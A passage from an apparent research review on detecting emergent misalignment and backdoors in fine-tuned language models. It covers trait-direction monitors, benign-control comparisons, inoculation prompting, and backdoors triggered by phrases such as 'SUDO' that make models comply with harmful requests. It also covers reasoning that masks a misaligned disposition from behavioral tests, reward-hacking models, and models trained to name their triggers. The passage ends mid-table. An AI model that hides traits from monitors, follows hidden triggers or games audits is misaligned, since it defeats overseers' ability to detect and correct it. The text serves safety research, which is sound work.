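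Nadaf's persona directions, described earlier, are a better candidate because they come from the same original model as the medical-advice study and the text is identical on both sides of the contrast. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers harmful. Removing them from a model already fine-tuned on harmful advice eliminated only about 36% of its misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while the medical-advice study's own direction eliminated 84%. The two experiments used different questions and graders, so the gap is only suggestive. But a purer direction may miss some of what drives the harmful answers, in which case a trace of zero along it would not rule out a leak.

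A direction for harm in general should also differ from one for harmful medical advice. Removing Nadaf's directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing Nadaf's directions also eliminated the bad advice that the data was meant to teach. Reckless advice in one field may be an instance of the broader character, in which case no direction would separate the two completely. Nadaf cautions that broad misalignment and the bad advice were measured with the same alignment scores, so anything that improved all the answers would reduce both. Testing whether they can be separated requires a model that, without a cue, gives bad medical advice and behaves normally on everything else.

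## Internal drift compared with a harmless fine-tune

In the inoculation study, the model trained on correct advice may have shown a large trace because the direction includes medical subject matter. Kaplan found a similar effect in October 2026 using directions unrelated to medicine. He fine-tuned two open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. He then measured their activations and answers.

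### Known doses and a null test

Every medical training set contained the same 6,000 questions. Kaplan varied only the share with subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose, and the rest had correct answers. For Qwen, the doses ranged from 0% to 100%, and each included all the harmful answers from the smaller doses. The models therefore had the same amount of training on the same subject. If a measurement rises steadily with the dose, it is responding to the harmful content, and the lowest dose that changes it shows how sensitive it is. Kaplan compared each model with the 0% model rather than the original model so that the general effects of medical fine-tuning would cancel out.

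His main behavioral test has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. The questions concern chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than a task requires. Another language model labels the answers, and only declining such a chance counts as aligned.

To measure how much the score varies by chance, Kaplan ran a *null test*. Each model answered every question twice with no change to the model in between, so the true difference between its two scores was zero. In 40 such comparisons, the scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers varied so little that the test could usually detect a drop of about 3 points. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, the drop had to be about 6.5 to 11 points.

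Because the null test does not cover differences between training runs, Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with different random seeds. The behavioral scores agreed within their intervals, but some internal readings differed by about 20% of the harmful data's full effect. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would be far too narrow.

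### Correct advice moves the readings too

Kaplan took the internal measurements with code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The code covers seven traits, including power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, it finds a direction in the original model's activations by contrasting system prompts that describe the trait with ones that describe its opposite. It uses activations at the last token before the answer begins, so the directions may reflect the kind of answer about to come. After fine-tuning, the code measures how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along each direction.

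Qwen's power-seeking reading was 43 units higher after fine-tuning on entirely harmful advice than after fine-tuning on entirely correct advice, where a unit is a thousandth of the typical length of the original model's activations. Fine-tuning on correct advice moved the reading about twice as far from the original model's, roughly 86 units, without making the model's answers more self-interested. If both shifts were in the same direction, the fully harmful model's reading was about 129 units from the original's, and attributing all of that to the harmful data would overestimate its effect threefold.

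Under the *benign-match criterion*, an internal trace is therefore evidence of a trait only if it differs from the trace of a model trained the same way on harmless data, and the difference exceeds the usual variation between training runs. Kaplan's 25% dose is a borderline case because it raised Qwen's power-seeking reading 9 units above the 0% model's, while two models trained on the same fully harmful data differed by 7. At the 50% dose, the excess was 21 units, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

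Nghiem and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took a dataset of reckless sports advice and had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. After training on the reckless answers, 7% to 26% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.5% after training on the safe ones. But training on the safe answers still moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones did, Qwen's 65% as far, and Mistral's and Gemma's only about a third as far. A harmless fine-tune of one model therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

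The pattern across the seven traits was more informative than the total distance. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers from all seven readings. For the Llama model trained on safe sports advice, it predicted a rate 21% as high as for the one trained on reckless advice. On three other datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the checkpoints with more than 6% misaligned answers. A monitor that used unrelated concepts instead, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9%, so the trait directions contain information about harm. But the monitor was trained to predict misaligned answers that were already occurring, so its accuracy is not evidence about traces in models that answer normally.

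Behavioral studies also use benign controls. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) pair 12 of their 13 harmful datasets with aligned answers to the same prompts. Training on the aligned answers barely changed the models' misalignment scores. Controls matter more for internal measurements, because harmless training can change those a lot while barely changing measured behavior.

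Harmless data can still have harmful effects. In Kaplan's study, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the rate at which models refused harmful requests, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. *DataShield* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning also raised models' readings along a direction for compliance, although the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the trait being studied is compliance with harmful requests, the harmless control may have some of it too, and subtracting the control's trace would hide part of a real change. An experimenter should check that the control does not show the trait, and also report the comparison with the original model.

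### A trace that the answers did not show

Kaplan's study also includes a case where dismissing a trace would have been a mistake. The table gives his results for Qwen. The internal reading is for power-seeking, expressed as a share of the 43-unit shift from the 0% model to the 100% model. The next two columns show how far, in percentage points, the share of aligned answers on self-interest fell below the 0% model's share.

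| Harmful share of training data | Internal reading | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 | 51% | 4% |
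| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 | 54% | 7% |

With reasoning on, the answers about self-interest stayed normal until the harmful share reached 90%, although the internal reading had been rising since 25%. At 75%, an assessor would have seen normal answers but a high internal reading. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often and gave harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions. The internal reading reflected a real disposition that the reasoning phase had kept out of the answers.

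This is consistent with the result for correct advice. Kaplan calculated the 71% relative to the 0% model, which already excluded the effect of harmless medical training. The reading was right in that comparison with a matched harmless fine-tune, but it is misleading when the baseline is the original model.

In Llama, the internal reading and the answers both rose with the dose, but they tracked each other less closely than in Qwen with reasoning off. At a 75% harmful share, Llama's power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while its answers about self-interest had reached only 61% of theirs. A matched reading can therefore indicate that a disposition has changed without indicating how much behavior has changed.

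Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, Kaplan stopped the reasoning after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished, and the drop in aligned answers shrank from 21 points to 5. He also looked for replies in which the model reached a misaligned conclusion and then gave an acceptable answer, but found only 6 among 349.

Reasoning also raised the 0% model's share of aligned answers from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences between models, but that can't account for a 30-point gap. A more serious weakness is that Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens before an answer and asked the question again. When he cut long reasoning short instead, a fall of about 4 points remained at the 75% dose, even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the answers with reasoning on were probably slightly less normal than the table suggests.

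*One Model, Two Modes* (2026) tested three models that process images and text and can answer with or without reasoning. They were consistently more vulnerable with reasoning on, so safety tests should cover both settings.

### Training without a deliberate cue

Kaplan's training prompts had no deliberate cue to indicate which questions had harmful answers, so the models had no conditional policy to learn. This makes the excess over the benign match easier to interpret, because the rule term in the earlier three-part sum should be close to zero. It also means the study can't show what a stored rule looks like. A trace of the same size in an inoculated model could have a different cause.

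The absence of reasoning may still have become an accidental cue for the trait. Kaplan's training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed how Qwen behaves when it answers directly. Alternatively, the trait may be present whether or not the model reasons, and reasoning may hide it by allowing the model's earlier safety training to override it.

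To test these explanations, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, aligned answers fell by 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Dots contain no written deliberation, so their effect suggests that the format matters. The larger effect of real reasoning suggests that its content matters too. The evidence for the filler effect is weak, since only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning excluded zero. As a better test, Kaplan proposes adding reasoning to the training examples. If the format was the cue, the drift should then appear with reasoning on.

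The accidental-cue explanation would change how to interpret the internal readings. Kaplan took them with reasoning off, the setting in which the answers also drifted. If the absence of reasoning is the cue, the readings all came from cued inputs, and the study has none from uncued inputs.

Repeating the readings after the model has reasoned, just before it answers, would help distinguish a masked trait from a closed gate. If the 75% model answered normally but still differed from the 0% model by about as much as before, that would support a masked trait. If the difference disappeared, the reasoning phase would have prevented or removed the internal shift, as a closed gate would.

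### Removing a shared axis

A benign match requires training another model. An experimenter who has many fine-tuned models but no benign one can instead estimate what the changes in those models have in common and remove it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without chat training, each on a different trait, such as self-preservation or cooperation. For each version, they measured how far the activations at layer 31 had moved, averaged over 50 neutral prompts.

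The cosine similarities between these 24 changes were all positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for pairs of traits that tend to be opposites in behavior. The changes had a shared axis, their common average direction, which accounted for about 52% of each one's length. If each change has unit length, it can be written as

d = 0.52u + e

where u is the shared axis at unit length and e is the part specific to that model, orthogonal to u. The similarity between two models is then

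d₁ · d₂ = 0.52² + e₁ · e₂ ≈ 0.27 + e₁ · e₂

Two models with unrelated specific parts would therefore still have a similarity of 0.27. A similarity of that size between a cued model and a harmful one would not be evidence that they share a trait.

Removing the axis can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model is trained to seek power and another to avoid it, and their changes are (5, 3) and (5, −3), where the first coordinate is the general effect of fine-tuning and the second is power-seeking. The cosine similarity is (25 − 9) / 34, or about 0.47, so the models look alike. Without the first coordinate, the changes are (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the similarity is −1.

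Hunter and colleagues did not find this reversal in their models. After they removed the shared axis, traits with opposite behavior were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. The remainder is therefore not a clean measure of the trait. It may also include differences in wording or subject between the training sets, since natural answers give cues about many behaviors at once.

The shared axis may itself contain something harmful. In another experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to elicit no particular trait. The model became somewhat less caring toward users and refused slightly fewer harmful requests. When they trained it on specific traits, the side effects on average made it more like its base model, the version before its developers trained it as an assistant. They suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning may undo some of that training. If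 so, removing what all fine-tunes have in common would hide a loss of safety. This explanation can't apply to the 24 models above, because they started from a base model.

In Nghiem and colleagues' results for Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless math problems and on bad medical advice moved the seven trait readings in almost the same direction, and the shifts differed mainly in size. The shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with a common axis. Removing that axis would leave only √(1 − 0.98²), or about a fifth, of each shift's length, and would delete most of the difference between the harmful and harmless models. Subtracting the harmless model's shift would preserve that difference, so subtraction is the better choice when a matched harmless model exists. Removing a shared axis is more useful for testing whether two models' changes resemble each other beyond the general effect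 of fine-tuning.

### Crossing the data with the prompt

A model trained with a cue needs a control for the cue as well as the data. Kosaraju and Muramalla (2025) included both in *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?*, a final project for a deep learning course at MIT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of training data (secure or insecure code) and prompt (a standard helpful prompt or an inoculation prompt that asked for insecure code). The model trained on secure code with the inoculation prompt is the kind of control the medical-advice study lacked.

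The table shows how far each fine-tuned model had moved, on neutral prompts such as harmless coding tasks, along an "evil" direction computed from the original model. A negative number is a shift away from evil. The last row and column contain the differences.

| Training data | Standard prompt | Inoculation prompt | Effect of the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | −2.9 | −10.5 | −7.6 |
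| Insecure code | −1.2 | −11.8 | −10.6 |
| Effect of insecure code | +1.7 | −1.3 | −3.0 |

The model trained on secure code had almost the same projection as the inoculated model (−11.8) under the same prompt, even though its training data contained nothing harmful. The −11.8 alone therefore doesn't show that inoculation moved the model away from the harm in its training data. Relative to secure code with the standard prompt, the total change is −11.8 − (−2.9) = −8.9. The inoculation prompt alone contributes −7.6, and insecure code alone contributes +1.7. The remaining −3.0 is the interaction, the effect of combining the two beyond the sum of their separate effects.

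Most of the shift therefore came from the prompt condition. Neither a leaked trait nor a rule linking the prompt to insecure code can explain that part, because it also appears after training on secure code. The secure-code model might have learned a different rule, to disregard the request, but the insecure-code model learned to comply with it, and both moved a similar distance in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that this part is a side effect of training with the prompt and testing without it. A leaked trait or a stored rule should instead show up in the effect of the insecure code or in its interaction with the prompt, and both are small.

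In the medical-advice study, by contrast, the inoculated models had smaller traces than the correct-advice model. The two studies used different models, data and directions, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A cue may not always shrink the trace, so experimenters should measure its effect in each setup.

The projections deserve little confidence. Kosaraju and Muramalla report no repeated runs or error bars for them, so the +1.7 and −3.0 could easily be due to chance. They average raw dot products over layers and traits, which gives more weight to layers with larger activations. Even the model trained on insecure code with the standard prompt moved slightly away from evil, so it is doubtful that the direction measured the trait in these models.

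Kosaraju and Muramalla's behavioral test also can't show whether emergent misalignment appeared or whether inoculation reduced it, because it measured compliance with 150 harmful requests instead of misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The compliance rate was 87% for the model trained on secure code with the standard prompt and 97% to 98% for the other three, which left almost no room to compare them. They conclude that inoculation prompting amplifies misaligned representations. But the inoculation prompt also raised compliance from 87% to 97% after training on secure code, so that increase did not depend on misaligned training data.

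The design also needs a third column for a neutral prompt, to show whether the shift depends on what the training prompt asks for or only on its absence at testing. Grant and colleagues found that the prompt's content can matter during training. They measured the cosine similarity between a model's "evil" direction and the direction in which "evil" training examples push its activations. It averaged 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with inoculation prompts, so asking for evil removed most of the push along the "evil" direction. These measurements used only harmful training data. Training a model on secure code with a neutral prompt would show whether the prompt's content also matters when the data is harmless.

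## What models reveal about their training on unrelated inputs

A projection on a trait direction is a single number, and much of it can come from harmless fine-tuning. An experimenter can get more detail by decoding the change in activations into words, or by asking the model what it learned. Both methods work on inputs unrelated to the training data, so they could show whether something the model learned with a cue is still present without the cue.

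### Decoding the change on random text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a way to work out what a model was fine-tuned on without seeing the data:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract one model's activations from the other's and average the result over all samples, separately for each of the five positions. Whatever varies from text to text mostly cancels out, which leaves a constant shift.
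3. Decode each average shift into words. The more successful of two techniques, called Patchscope, inserts the shift into a prompt in which the model has to repeat words. The model's next word then acts as a translation of the shift.
4. Add a magnified copy of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. The magnification is the largest that still gives coherent text.

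The paper applied these steps to 33 models, none of which had a trigger. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to play a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 decoded words were relevant to the training. With the magnified shift added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

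The paper tested how informative these readings were by giving them to an investigating agent, GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded its descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and a 4 required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
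|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent therefore learned more from the readings than from 50 rounds of questioning. The readings remained useful when the experimenters compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, even though those two models differ in many more ways. Chat training itself, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

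The cat-loving model is the clearest evidence that such a trace can reflect a trait. It learned the preference from number sequences that never mentioned cats, so the subject and format of its training data can't explain why its readings included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The harmful-advice models are harder to interpret because the subject matter and the harmful trait came from the same training text. The agent, using only the readings, reliably noticed bad training data or abnormal behavior in three of the six models. But under the benign-match criterion, a word such as "investments" is evidence of a harmful trait only if a model trained on sound financial advice does not also produce it.

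### What the constant shift does

The paper next tested whether the models use this shift. Let a be the fine-tuned model's activation, a₀ the original model's activation on the same text, and u the average shift scaled to unit length. The experimenters replaced a with

a − ((a − a₀) · u) u

This restores the original value along u and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, if a₀ is (2, 1, 1), a is (5, 5, 4) and u is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then fine-tuning has moved the vector 5 units along u. The replacement is (5, 5, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 1, 4).

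In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had learned false facts, the replacement made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict. It made ordinary web text easier to predict for Qwen and Llama. For Gemma, web text became slightly harder to predict, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect. The paper concludes that the shift is a form of overfitting. Because every training document is about the same subject, a model can reduce its error by assigning that subject a higher probability everywhere.

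If that is right, more varied training data should weaken the shift, and it did. Adding even 4,000 samples of web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the readable trace, and with 40,000 added samples the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma. A model can therefore retain most of what it learned while the trace on unrelated text fades.

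The variety of the training data matters when comparing models trained with different kinds of cue. Training data for a backdoor often includes many ordinary examples without the trigger, which probably weaken a constant shift as the web text did. In the study of inoculated medical models, every training example concerned medicine. If a backdoored model showed a smaller trace than an inoculated one on inputs without the cue, the reason might be its more varied data rather than a stricter dependence on the cue.

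### A word the model knows but withholds

The word-guessing models show why decoded content can differ from behavior. Cywiński and colleagues trained each model to keep one word secret ("smile", "leaf" or "gold") and to give hints that help the user guess it. Each model needs some representation of its word to choose good hints, but it has learned not to say the word.

Suppose an auditor decodes "gold" from one of these models while it processes an unrelated sentence. The auditor could correctly conclude that the model has learned something about gold, but it would be a mistake to predict that the model will output "gold" when asked for its secret. The word influences the model's hints, which might mention metal or jewelry. A trace can therefore represent content that affects a model's behavior even though the model is not disposed to state it.

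When giving advice, a model might represent a dangerous answer in order to avoid recommending it. A decoder that returned words for the danger would not show whether the model was about to recommend the answer or avoid it. The word-guessing models are an imperfect test of hidden content because they talk openly about the game, and agents did very well on them without the readings.

### Fragments of a name

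A decoded word may also be weak evidence of what the model has learned beyond the word itself. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, a trait such as loving ravens, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning on answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven." They then asked the models to continue lists of numbers and other text unrelated to animals. When they banned the outputs that revealed a trait, it often appeared in another permitted output, which the title compares to a squeezed balloon bulging elsewhere.

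When a prompt told Qwen that it loved a particular animal, it wrote larger numbers for heavier or faster animals. Across 28 animals, the balance between large and small numbers had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of body weight and 0.49 with the logarithm of top speed. When Kim and Choi held the model's activations at neutral values along directions for size and speed, the spread between animals fell by about half. Holding two random directions had no such effect. The model was therefore using the animal's properties, even though the task never mentioned animals.

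Fine-tuning changed the models more narrowly than prompting did. In number lists, the token that fine-tuning promoted most, out of about 150,000, was usually the first fragment of the animal's name or close to it. For the chub, a freshwater fish, that fragment was "ch". "Fish", which the prompt had promoted strongly, ranked only 2,588th. When Kim and Choi banned digits and the full name, the chub model wrote words such as "chum", and the quoll model wrote "quinoa". When they also banned the fragment, they could no longer detect the trait in the output.

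This pattern follows from the training data. Only the animal's name in each answer depended on the animal, so training mainly made that name more probable. The increase occurred in almost every context but was larger in those resembling "favorite animal is the". Even after "The capital of France is", the log-probability of the fragment rose by an average of 2.7, which multiplies its probability by about 15 (e^2.7). The fragment was presumably very unlikely there before training, so the model can still answer Paris.

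Most importantly for reading traces, the push did not depend on the attitude in the training data. Kim and Choi trained models to like an animal, dislike it, or merely mention it. All of them promoted its name about equally, in contexts about both liking and disliking. An auditor who found the fragment could therefore infer that the animal had been prominent in training, but not how the model had learned to treat it. Similarly, a model trained to warn people about a poison might promote its name as strongly as a model trained to recommend it.

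These models learned from only 200 short answers about an animal, mixed with 400 unrelated ones. Harmful advice doesn't center on a single name that training could make more likely, so thousands of varied examples of it may well teach something more conceptual. The words "tiger" and "kitty" in the cat-loving model's readings may be a sign of such conceptual learning, but Patchscope passes the shift through the rest of the model, which could turn a push toward "cat" into related words. A better test would compare models trained on opposite attitudes to the same subject, since their traces should differ only if they reflect the attitude and not just the vocabulary.

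### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

If a model could state its rule when the cue was absent, that would be more direct evidence than a decoded word. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., January 2025) reported that some fine-tuned models could report having a backdoor without seeing its trigger. One of the paper's tasks used the risk-taking backdoor that Wang and colleagues later trained into Gemma. The ability is unreliable, since the Gemma model did not show it.

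Answering "yes" to a question about backdoors does not show that a model can state the rule it learned. A model trained on a mixture of risky and safe choices might answer "yes" because its tendencies had become unusual or inconsistent. To rule this out, the comparison model must have been trained on the same triggers and the same mixture of choices, with no connection between them. If only the backdoored model answers "yes", its answer depends on having learned the connection, but it may still be unable to identify the trigger.

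Later experiments found that models can report the behavior much more easily than the trigger. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced 4,760 fine-tunes, each of which brought up a specific topic when the user's message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 to train a single LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They then tested the adapter on the other 100 without giving the code. On a 5-point scale of similarity to the true topic, the answers from one Qwen model averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

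Goel and colleagues then trained adapters to report the three-digit prefix that identified the code. The adapters never gave the right prefix on any of the five base models, each tested on 100 fine-tunes. Goel and colleagues suggest that recovering a trigger may be inherently harder than reporting the topic. A network can recognize a code without storing it in a form that is easy to reproduce, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled version without being able to print the password. To report the topic, the adapter may only need to set off some version of the behavior.

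That last possibility limits what we can conclude from the success with topics. The adapter may be substituting for the code and activating the topic so that the model can describe it, rather than reading content that was already active without the code. The topic must be stored in the weights, but the experiment does not show that the model without the adapter represents it when the code is absent.

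Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up the method in *Introspection Adapters* and found a similar gap. They applied an adapter to nine models trained to comply with harmful requests when these were written in a cipher. For seven, a summary of the adapter's answers correctly identified the loss of refusals at least once in five runs. The answers never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had never learned to write. In another model, trained to exploit the biases of an automated scoring system, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 learned habits but not the goal that connected them.

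This explanation also applies to many inoculated models. If fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the answers, the system prompt influences those answers, but the model never learns to produce the prompt itself. Such a model could follow its rule precisely and still be unable to state it, so its failure to mention the cue is poor evidence that it has no conditional policy. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) often identified part of a trigger from the weight changes alone, although the trace was a correlate of the trigger and not its mechanism.

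### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to train models to state their own backdoor triggers. They gave Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters five different backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and another was triggered by the phrase "brutally Scottish". They then told each model what a backdoor is and asked it to propose its own trigger, using prompts that did not contain the trigger.

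In Shen and colleagues' initial tests on two of the backdoors, models with ordinary fine-tuning scored zero at guessing the trigger, even when only the best of 200 guesses counted. The score measures how much a guess overlaps with the true trigger, with 1 for an exact match. Models often fail to reverse what they learn, so a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behavior may not be able to go from the behavior to the trigger. Betley and colleagues had addressed this by adding reversed training examples, in which the model sees an answer and writes the question. That helped larger models, but in Shen and colleagues' tests it raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04.

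Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which makes guesses more likely if they earn a high reward. They attached each guess to ten prompts, ran these through a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and measured how often the bad behavior appeared. If S is that success rate and L is a score that favors short guesses, the reward is

reward = S × (1 + L) / 2

A short guess that does nothing scores zero. One model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. It later proposed "SUDO" with a meaningless string added, which scored 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.98. After training, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 across the five backdoors. For four of the backdoors, the reward jumped suddenly.

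These models can name a trigger that is absent from the input, which is the most direct evidence so far that information about a conditional policy can be available without the cue. The source of that information is less clear. Because the reward shows which guesses work, the model could find the trigger by searching, much as an outsider could by testing phrases on it. Shen and colleagues also stored the most successful guesses and fed them back into training, which makes the process more like a search.

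Blind search probably doesn't explain every case. The published settings allow roughly 8,000 guesses per model, far too few to find a phrase such as "brutally Scottish" by trying random pairs of words. The models must have been more likely than chance to propose the right words. Reinforcement learning started from models already trained on the reversed examples, some of which had taught them to write prompts containing the trigger. The models may have guessed a phrase they had already learned to write, then learned from the reward that it was the right answer.

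Two further experiments could separate these explanations. In one, a clean model would propose triggers and the backdoored model would score them. If the clean model found working triggers as quickly as the backdoored model did, search alone would be enough to explain the result. In the other, reinforcement learning would start from a backdoored model that had never seen reversed examples. If that model still succeeded, it would be much better evidence that the model could draw on the rule it follows.

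### Access to the rule or a changed tendency

Models' reports about traits that have no trigger often have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied models that described themselves accurately after learning to take risks or write insecure code. Adding a single vector to the original model's activations reproduced nearly all of this effect. For risky choices, every scored answer was accurate, both with fine-tuning and with the vector alone.

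One of their questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Answering it is itself a choice between risk and safety, so a model with a stronger tendency toward risk would answer "risk" without knowing anything about itself. Wang and colleagues examined the vectors that fine-tuning added to their models. For traits without a trigger, the vectors pointed along nearly the same line whether the model was reading training examples or an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. A vector from a model trained to play safe decoded to words such as "cautious". Such a constant shift could produce both the behavior and the self-report.

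A changed tendency, such as a general inclination toward risk, can't explain how a model names the arbitrary code or phrase that triggers risky behavior. Correctly naming the trigger is therefore stronger evidence that the model has access to the rule than describing the trait is, provided that the experimenter has ruled out search and memorized text.

Shenoy and colleagues found evidence that information about a fine-tuned model's behavior is easy to draw out of the model. Adding one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct self-reports. The vector was the same for every fine-tuned model, so the descriptions of particular behaviors had to come from the models themselves. They do not claim that this amounts to introspection in the strict sense, and their adapters also produced reports of behaviors that the models did not have.

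In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether a model's self-reports reflect what it has learned or merely echo its training data. They examined a model at five points while it was learning to answer in French after a trigger, training a new adapter at each point to elicit self-reports. While the trigger had little effect on the model's language, at most 8% of their questions elicited a correct report. Once the trigger had a strong effect, more than half did. Correct reports therefore depended on the model having learned the behavior.

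These results still provide little evidence about whether the model can access the rule. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained each adapter to move the model's activations toward their average state on its own training examples, including those with the trigger. The adapter therefore carried information from triggered inputs into the test without the trigger. The grader also accepted "I switch to writing my responses in French" as a correct report, so a model could pass by describing the trait without mentioning the trigger.

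The same study shows that a model may fail to report a trait that its activations reveal. Three of the models had developed broad bad behavior from narrow training data. None of them described it correctly without an adapter, so an auditor who relied on unaided self-reports would have missed all three. One had learned to answer questions about numbers with the names of cities that used to be German, such as Danzig, and had begun to bring up German nationalism in other contexts. Its activations appeared to carry a German theme even on ordinary instructions. The other two, which gave false answers or dangerous advice, showed no comparable signal on those instructions.

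*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether accurate self-reports can establish introspection at all, arguing that different internal processes can produce identical reports. In one example, models had to detect whether someone had altered their activations. Every altered trial also put the model in an unusual state, so a model that answered correctly may have detected only that its state was unusual. The question about backdoors has the same weakness if the comparison models had ordinary training, because the models with backdoors would then also be the ones with unusual training.

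*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a report must depend causally on the state it describes and be more than an impulse put into words. A model that names the chub as its favorite animal because training made it more likely to output "ch" would not meet this standard, even if the answer were accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise calls for mechanistic evidence that the behavior and the report share a causal process.

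An experimenter could test whether a model's report of its trigger depends on the mechanism that implements its conditional policy by training two models on the same behavior with different triggers. After both models had learned to name their triggers, the experimenter would transfer the components that recognize the trigger from the first model to the second. If the second model then responded to the first model's trigger and named it, the report would depend on that mechanism. If it responded to the new trigger but still named its original one, the report would come from information stored separately.

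## Prompts that resemble the cue without matching it

Many rules fit a model's behavior on both cued and uncued inputs. Prompts that partly resemble the cue can distinguish these rules, and can also help distinguish a rule from a trait that has leaked beyond the cue.

Suppose three invented models give harmful answers whenever fine-tuning has shifted their activations by more than 5 units along the trait direction. The table shows each model's shift for four prompts and each prompt's similarity to the cue, from 0 to 1.

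| Prompt | Resemblance to the cue | Sharp rule | Broad gate | Sharp rule plus leaked trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue itself | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| The cue reworded | 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Same form, different content | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| An ordinary prompt | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The broad gate produces a shift equal to ten times the prompt's resemblance to the cue, while the leaked trait adds 2 units on every input. After an ordinary prompt, both models have the same trace and answer normally. As prompts get closer to the cue, the trace grows in the model with the broad gate, but it stays at 2 in the model with the leaked trait until the cue appears. The broad gate can also produce a strong trace without harmful answers, as it does for the prompt that has the cue's form but different content.

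Real prompts also affect the original model, so each test needs its result under the same prompt for comparison.

### Remedies that leave a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the harmful data, fine-tuning on good data afterward, and presenting the harmful answers as something the user or developer had requested, as inoculation prompting does. They compared answers to ordinary questions with answers to questions that shared some feature with the harmful training data.

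| Model | Training data | Feature added to the test | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
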